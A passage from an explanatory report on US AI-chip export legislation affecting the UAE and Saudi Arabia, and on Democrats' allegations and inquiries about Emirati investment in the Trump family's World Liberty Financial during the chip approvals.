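- **Attestations.** An American company, or another organisation the secretary considers reliable, regularly confirms that it can account for every chip. An American company must also certify that it keeps secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.

The secretary could also approve other methods. The bill would not direct the secretary to require a "kill switch" for disabling chips remotely or any location check that needs hardware changes.

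In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, objected that an earlier version of the act called only for "periodic" inspections. Rehman argued that a company that knew when auditors were coming could hide the evidence. The June version has the same wording.

None of these methods detects remote access. For that, the cloud company has to find out who really owns each customer, and someone has to audit that screening.

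Nvidia has started to introduce tracking without waiting for a law to require it. On 30 November 2026, it said it would require "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software if they operate outside the United States. The software can track processors for US government audits, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

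### Would the bills in Congress reach the Gulf?

Two of the four main bills, the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act, are close to being included in the annual defence bill. By October 2026 the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add the two chip bills and a third on chipmaking equipment. Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. Negotiators had not released the final text, so the provisions could still change, and neither bill was law by 5 December.

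Moving the UAE out of Country Group D:4 makes little difference to these bills, because they do not use that group to define which countries they cover. The UAE's entry into group A:5 matters more, but only for an early version of the GAIN AI Act.

**The Chip Security Act** would apply to both Gulf countries. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in the House during Trump's Gulf trip, and U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) lists Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi among the co-sponsors. Warren and the Republican Tom Cotton introduced it in the Senate. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

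The June text would give Commerce a year to put the requirement into force. If the bill became law in December 2026, G42 could buy chips for many months before the checks became compulsory. Commerce could, however, verify the location of chips already exported. The secretary could set different requirements for different regions and companies, and could waive them after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed justification.

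**The AI OVERWATCH Act** is mainly about China. Warren and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced it in the Senate, and Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, is the House sponsor. The bill would ban sales of the most powerful chips to "countries of concern". Congress would have 30 days to review licences for less powerful chips before Commerce issued them, much as it reviews arms sales.

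The June text, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33 Offered by Mr. Mast of Florida* (2026), would not make the UAE or Saudi Arabia a country of concern, so Congress would gain no power to review a sale to G42 or Humain. It names China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia and lets the secretary of state add other countries that are under American arms embargoes. The restrictions would still apply to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in the Gulf.

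That version would even loosen some controls on Saudi Arabia. An American company that Commerce designated as trusted could send chips there without a licence if it kept ownership and control of them. To qualify, a company would have to guard against unauthorised remote access, screen its customers, undergo annual audits or attest to its compliance, and keep at least half its AI computing power in the United States. These conditions are close to what critics wanted for the Gulf, but Humain could not use the exemption for chips it owned.

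G42 might be able to use the exemption if it became an American company. The June text limits ownership by investors from countries of concern to 10%, and Emirati investors would not count towards that limit. Commerce would still have to decide whether to trust the company. A separate clause requires Commerce to consider extending the exemption to allied countries, but it uses the list of allies as it stood on 1 January 2026, before the UAE joined group A:5.

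The final version may go further on remote access. Faisal reports that it includes language backed by Senator Dave McCormick to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in overseas data centres. Depending on its wording, the provision could meet one of the critics' main demands for the Gulf without naming the UAE or Saudi Arabia.

**The GAIN AI Act** addressed the chip shortage. Banks and Warren proposed that companies offer advanced chips to American buyers for at least 15 business days before selling them to a country of concern, and certify that they had no backlog of American orders. Their September 2025 amendment, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), defined a country of concern as one that US intelligence judged to be hosting, or intending to host, a military or intelligence facility linked to a country under a comprehensive US arms embargo. The UAE could have qualified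 because of the suspected Chinese base there, and Warren still described it as a country of concern in the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026).

The same amendment exempted countries in group A:5 from its licence requirement, so if it had become law in that form, the July 2026 rule would have exempted the UAE. Only sales to unlisted Emirati buyers, which need a licence under BIS's own rules, would still have required the certification. The House version would not have covered either Gulf country because it applied to Country Groups D:5 and E, which contain embargoed countries and countries the US accuses of sponsoring terrorism, according to Digital Policy Alert's *GAIN AI Act of 2025 (HR5885) introduced to House of Representatives*.

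The Senate passed a version of GAIN in its defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators removed it that December after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. Some analysts also opposed GAIN, and CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* argued that it would revive key features of the AI Diffusion Rule. GAIN is not among the chip bills that Scott approved for the 2026 defence bill.

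**The SCALE Act** is Moolenaar's proposal. In June 2026 he said it would create "a clear export control standard" and complement BIS's confirmation that Chinese companies abroad need licences, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026). He did not say whether the standard would apply to sales to the UAE or Saudi Arabia. Scott's list does not include this bill either.

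## What did Democrats allege about the Trump family's crypto business, and what did they demand?

Democrats alleged that Emirati investors enriched the Trump family while the UAE was seeking American chips, and that the money may have influenced the government's decisions. Starting in May 2025, they asked ethics officials, inspectors general, the Treasury and Republican committee chairs to investigate. None of these requests appears to have led to a hearing or published findings. In November 2026 Democrats won both chambers of Congress, so from January 2027 they can issue subpoenas.

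The allegation involves two transactions that are easy to confuse. In the first, a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon bought almost half of World Liberty Financial. In the second, MGX used World Liberty's token to pay for a stake in a different company.

### The sale of 49% of World Liberty

Trump and his sons launched World Liberty in September 2024 with property developer Steve Witkoff and his sons, Zach and Alex. On 16 January 2025, four days before Trump's inauguration, representatives of Sheikh Tahnoon signed a contract to buy 49% of the company for $500 million. Eric Trump signed for the sellers. The public learned of the sale a year later from a Wall Street Journal report, excerpted in Political Wire's *‘Spy Sheikh’ Bought Secret Stake in Trump Company* (2026). A World Liberty spokesperson then confirmed the sale to Fortune (2026).

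The price valued the whole company at about $1.02 billion ($500 million divided by 0.49). The buyers agreed to pay half up front. According to the Journal, $187 million of that $250 million was to go to Trump family entities and at least $31 million to entities affiliated with the Witkoffs. At least 87% of the first payment was therefore to go to the two families rather than to the business.

Senator Elizabeth Warren said in a July 2026 statement published by the Senate Banking Committee that Trump himself had made $263 million from the deal. That is more than his whole family's reported share of the first payment, so it probably includes money from the second.

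*American National Security for Sale*, a June 2026 report by Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee, traces the background, drawing mainly on news coverage. Trump named Witkoff his Middle East envoy after the 2024 election. Witkoff then travelled to the UAE for a crypto conference and met Sheikh Tahnoon. About a week after the trip, associates of the sheikh set up two companies called Aryam Investment 1, one in Delaware and one in Abu Dhabi, and Aryam bought the stake.

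After the sale, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel, Martin Edelman, joined World Liberty's board. Another G42 executive, Fiacc Larkin, became World Liberty's chief strategic adviser while keeping his job at G42. The president's family was therefore in business with the managers of a company that needed his administration's permission to buy chips.

### MGX's $2 billion payment in USD1

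In May 2025 World Liberty announced that MGX would use World Liberty's token, USD1, to pay for a $2 billion stake in Binance, a large crypto exchange. The deal gave MGX no shares in World Liberty.

World Liberty still gained, because the issuer of a dollar-pegged token can keep the interest on the money it takes in. It receives a dollar for each token and promises to return it when someone hands the token back. In the meantime, it can put the dollars into safe assets, such as US government debt. The $2 billion itself was not profit, since World Liberty owed it to whoever held the tokens. In a press release, Senator Chris Murphy's office likened the arrangement to a "$2 billion bank deposit", although it also loosely described MGX as investing in the token.

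At a yield of 4%, $2 billion earns $80 million a year. The Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million of that, according to a Bloomberg estimate quoted in the staff report. The income lasts only while someone holds the tokens, and Binance still held more than $2 billion of them in July 2025. The deal also raised the value of USD1 in circulation from $127 million to more than $2.1 billion.

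According to the staff report, Sheikh Tahnoon owns and controls MGX. If so, his side was bringing business to a company it already half owned, and it presumably shared in the interest.

### How the dates line up

| Date | World Liberty and its Emirati partners | Chip decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 16 January 2025 | Sheikh Tahnoon's representatives sign for the 49% stake | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule the same week |
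| 1 May 2025 | World Liberty announces that MGX will pay Binance in USD1 | |
| Mid-May 2025 | | BIS announces the end of the Diffusion Rule; Trump announces the UAE chip agreement |
| 19 November 2025 | | Commerce approves chips for G42 and Humain |
| 31 January 2026 | The Journal reveals the 49% stake | |
| 10 July 2026 | | BIS exempts G42 from chip licences |
| August 2026 | The Journal reports that the sheikh also took 49% of the family's planned bank | |

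Witkoff co-founded World Liberty and, as envoy, reportedly argued for the UAE chip deal, which security concerns had delayed. World Liberty said in May 2025 that he was "fully divesting" from the company, but months later the White House said he was still doing so.

David Sacks, the AI adviser who had met Sheikh Tahnoon and defended the deals, worked part-time for the government and kept his venture capital firm, under White House ethics waivers. Democrats wanted to know whether he was profiting from foreign crypto deals, but he is not publicly known to have a stake in World Liberty.

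### What Democrats asked for in 2025

During 2025, Democrats knew about the USD1 deal but not the share sale. In early May, Warren and Jeff Merkley of Oregon asked the Office of Government Ethics to investigate the deal. That office reviews officials' financial disclosures but cannot prosecute, and the main criminal law on conflicts of interest does not cover the president.

On 14 May three senior House Democrats, Gerald Connolly, Joe Morelle and Jamie Raskin, asked the Treasury for all suspicious activity reports tied to Trump's crypto ventures, CoinDesk (2025) reported. Banks file these reports when they suspect crimes such as money laundering. Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut opened his own inquiry into World Liberty the same month. In November 2026 he still listed the company among those that had failed to cooperate.

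Democrats also tried to block arms sales to the UAE, using Congress's formal right to object to such sales. The State Department approved the sale of $1.4 billion of helicopters and F-16 parts on 13 May 2025. Two days later Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Sara Jacobs of California introduced joint resolutions of disapproval, which could have stopped the arms sales but not the chip exports. They objected mainly because, they said, the UAE was arming the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group fighting in Sudan's war. The UAE denies this. Murphy led a parallel effort in the Senate and also cited the crypto deal. In June most senators voted against bringing his resolution on the UAE to the floor.

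In September the New York Times published an investigation of the chip and USD1 deals. Warren and Elissa Slotkin of Michigan then asked inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, to investigate whether Trump, his family, Witkoff and Sacks were profiting from foreign crypto deals. No inspector general appears to have published findings.

Murphy and Warren followed up with the White House and the Office of Government Ethics about Witkoff's financial disclosure form. They raised three problems:

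- No agency ethics official had signed it or stated that Witkoff was complying with ethics law.
- Witkoff gave 30 June 2025 as the date of his appointment and said he had held no other federal post, although he had been representing the administration abroad since the start of the year.
- He had sold $120 million of one holding, but the form did not identify it, so nobody could tell how much of World Liberty he still owned.

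The two senators asked for answers by 1 December 2025, including any legal analysis of whether the Emirati investment was tied to the chip deal. It is unclear whether they received a reply. The missing signature and the appointment date are faults in the paperwork, but the unidentified holding matters more because Witkoff may still have owned part of World Liberty while he was promoting the chip sale.

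### What they asked for after the share sale became public

After the Journal's report, Democrats could point to a payment made before any of the Trump administration's chip decisions. On 4 February 2026 Ro Khanna of California, by then the senior Democrat on the House China committee, sent two letters. In one, he told World Liberty to keep all documents about its dealings with the administration and foreign investors, according to the lawyers Cooke, Sokolove and Schenk (2026).

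Khanna sent the other letter to the US Attorney for Delaware, where one of the Aryam companies was registered. He alone signed it, and House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) published it. He did not ask for a prosecution. He wrote that he wanted to make the office aware of the sale, and raised the constitutional ban on officials taking "emoluments", or payments, from a foreign state. No public case has followed. The law is unsettled because courts never finally decided the emoluments suits from Trump's first term. World Liberty could also argue that it dealt with a private investor, not the Emirati state.

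Two weeks later Meeks and 40 other House Democrats asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to investigate World Liberty, as Meeks's office announced in *Rep. Gregory W. Meeks Leads Probe into Trump Family’s $500 Million Deal* (2026). A Treasury agency also had to decide whether to grant the company the national bank charter it was seeking.

Warren's staff report, released in June, lists ten actions since March 2025 as benefiting the UAE, including the chip approvals and the government's clearance of G42's investment in the American chip company Cerebras. Two of the actions concern Binance. Regulators dropped a lawsuit against it four weeks after the USD1 announcement, and Trump pardoned its founder, Changpeng Zhao, in October 2025.

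The report is partisan, and parts of it overstate the evidence. One of the ten "policy actions" is an announcement by G42 itself. Others, such as ending the Diffusion Rule and speeding up reviews of foreign investors, applied to many countries. The summary also claims that UAE-based crypto companies benefited from "overturned convictions", but the pardon went to Zhao, who is an individual, and a pardon does not overturn a conviction. Still, readers can use the footnotes to check most claims against news reports, and the report says only that the decisions "raise the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme.

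On 23 June five senior Democrats (Warren, Blumenthal, Gary Peters, Richard Durbin and Ron Wyden) asked for immediate hearings in a letter to the five Republicans who chaired their committees and Blumenthal's subcommittee (Senate Democrats, 2026). The Democrats wanted officials to explain under oath what they had known about the payments, and when. The Defiant noted that the decision lay with the Republican chairs. Democrats repeated the request on 10 July, which suggests that the chairs had not agreed.

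BIS exempted G42 from chip licences that day. Warren demanded that Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testify about what she called a "corrupt deal". She also said Congress should not pass crypto legislation unless it stopped the president and his family from profiting from crypto. On 23 July she used a legal power, probably the 2018 law's provision for ranking members, to demand records about the enforcement of chip controls on China, not about the Emirati deal. Her committee's Democrats announced the demand in *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute to Require the Trump Administration to Turn* (2026).

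In August the Journal reported that Sheikh Tahnoon and other investors had taken 49% of the family's bank venture through a separate company, according to The Block's *UAE ‘spy sheikh’ takes 49% stake in Trump family’s bank venture* (2026). The financial relationship had therefore grown since the first sale became public.

### What the White House, World Liberty and Witkoff answered

Trump said he had not known about the 49% sale. "My sons are handling that — my family is handling it," he told reporters, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Denies Knowledge of $500 Million Abu Dhabi Crypto Stake* (2026). The White House said that his assets were in a trust managed by his children and that there were "no conflicts of interest," The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In August, the White House gave the same answer about the bank.

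The trust does less to resolve Trump's conflict of interest than the White House implied. His children can run the business without him, but he still benefits when it makes money, and he knows what it owns. His claim that he did not know about the payment is more relevant, because a president could not have acted in return for a payment he did not know about, but outsiders cannot yet test that claim.

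World Liberty confirmed the sale but said neither Trump nor Steve Witkoff was involved. The White House said Witkoff did not take part in official matters that could affect his finances. That is hard to reconcile with reports that he pushed for the chip deal while still selling his stake.

### Does the timing show an exchange?

Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed to pay the Trump family before the administration made any chip decision, and the USD1 announcement came two weeks before the largest of those decisions. This timing cannot show why officials decided as they did.

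The administration had other reasons to sell the chips. It wanted to keep Chinese suppliers out of the Gulf. Nvidia and the American cloud companies wanted the business, and the UAE was promising $1.4 trillion of investment. The Biden administration had also approved some advanced chips for the UAE.

Saudi Arabia's Humain got approval on the same day as the UAE's G42 and on the same published terms, although no Saudi stake in World Liberty has come to light. This suggests the administration would have approved some Gulf sales without the Emirati money. The comparison is imperfect because other members of the Trump family had business in the region. NPR's *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records for upcoming* (2026) quotes a letter to Trump's son-in-law Jared Kushner that refers to billions of dollars in fees and investments with ties to Middle Eastern states. Also, in July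 2026 only the UAE received exemptions, which BIS attributed to defence ties and Emirati help in the Iran war.

The New York Times investigation found no evidence that anyone had explicitly offered the chips in return for the USD1 deal, or the reverse. The Journal's account of the share sale did not document such an offer either. A bribery case would be hard to make without one, because prosecutors would have to prove that an official agreed to act in return for the payment.

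The conflict-of-interest argument requires much less evidence. An official has a conflict when he can make decisions that affect someone who is paying him or his family, whether or not the payment changes those decisions. By that definition, the confirmed share sale is enough to create a conflict.

### What the November 2026 elections change

Democrats will control both chambers when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. They won at least 51 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Scripps News' *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans* (2026). *‘Lawyer up’* (Gioino, 2026) reported NBC's estimate that they would finish with about 248 of the 435 House seats. They will not have the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so the change matters most for investigations.

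Robert Garcia of California, who is due to chair the House Oversight Committee, sent 12 preservation notices on 18 November, telling recipients to keep records his committee might want. House Oversight Democrats' *Incoming Oversight Chairman Robert Garcia Launches Document Preservation Letters on Trump Family* (2026) lists World Liberty as a subject of two of them, the letters to Donald Trump Jr. and Eric Trump. Neither letter mentions the UAE, G42 or chips, but Garcia asked both men to preserve all records relevant to their roles at World Liberty, which should cover the 49% sale that Eric Trump signed. Stevenson (2026) points out in *5 high-profile Trump allies facing scrutiny from Democrats* that the notices do not establish wrongdoing.

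Blumenthal's demands relate more directly to the Emirati money, because his inquiry into World Liberty covers investments from foreign governments. On 5 November he wrote to World Liberty and Binance again, as his office announced in *Blumenthal Sends Warning to Targets of Investigations into Crypto Corruption, Immigration Abuses* (2026). He warned that the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which he is due to chair, will consider other ways to obtain the records if the companies do not hand them over voluntarily by 4 January.

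The White House has signalled it will resist. Its counsel, Will Scharf, warned Garcia on 9 November that Democratic investigations "may cross the line into blatant criminality", a claim legal experts broadly rejected, NPR reported. On 18 November Scharf effectively dismissed Democrats' requests for the rest of the year because they were not in the majority, according to Associated Press' *US Democrats prepare probes into Trump family, administration ahead of taking control* (2026). Democrats will take the majority on 3 January, and their new chairs will then be able to subpoena private companies, including World Liberty.
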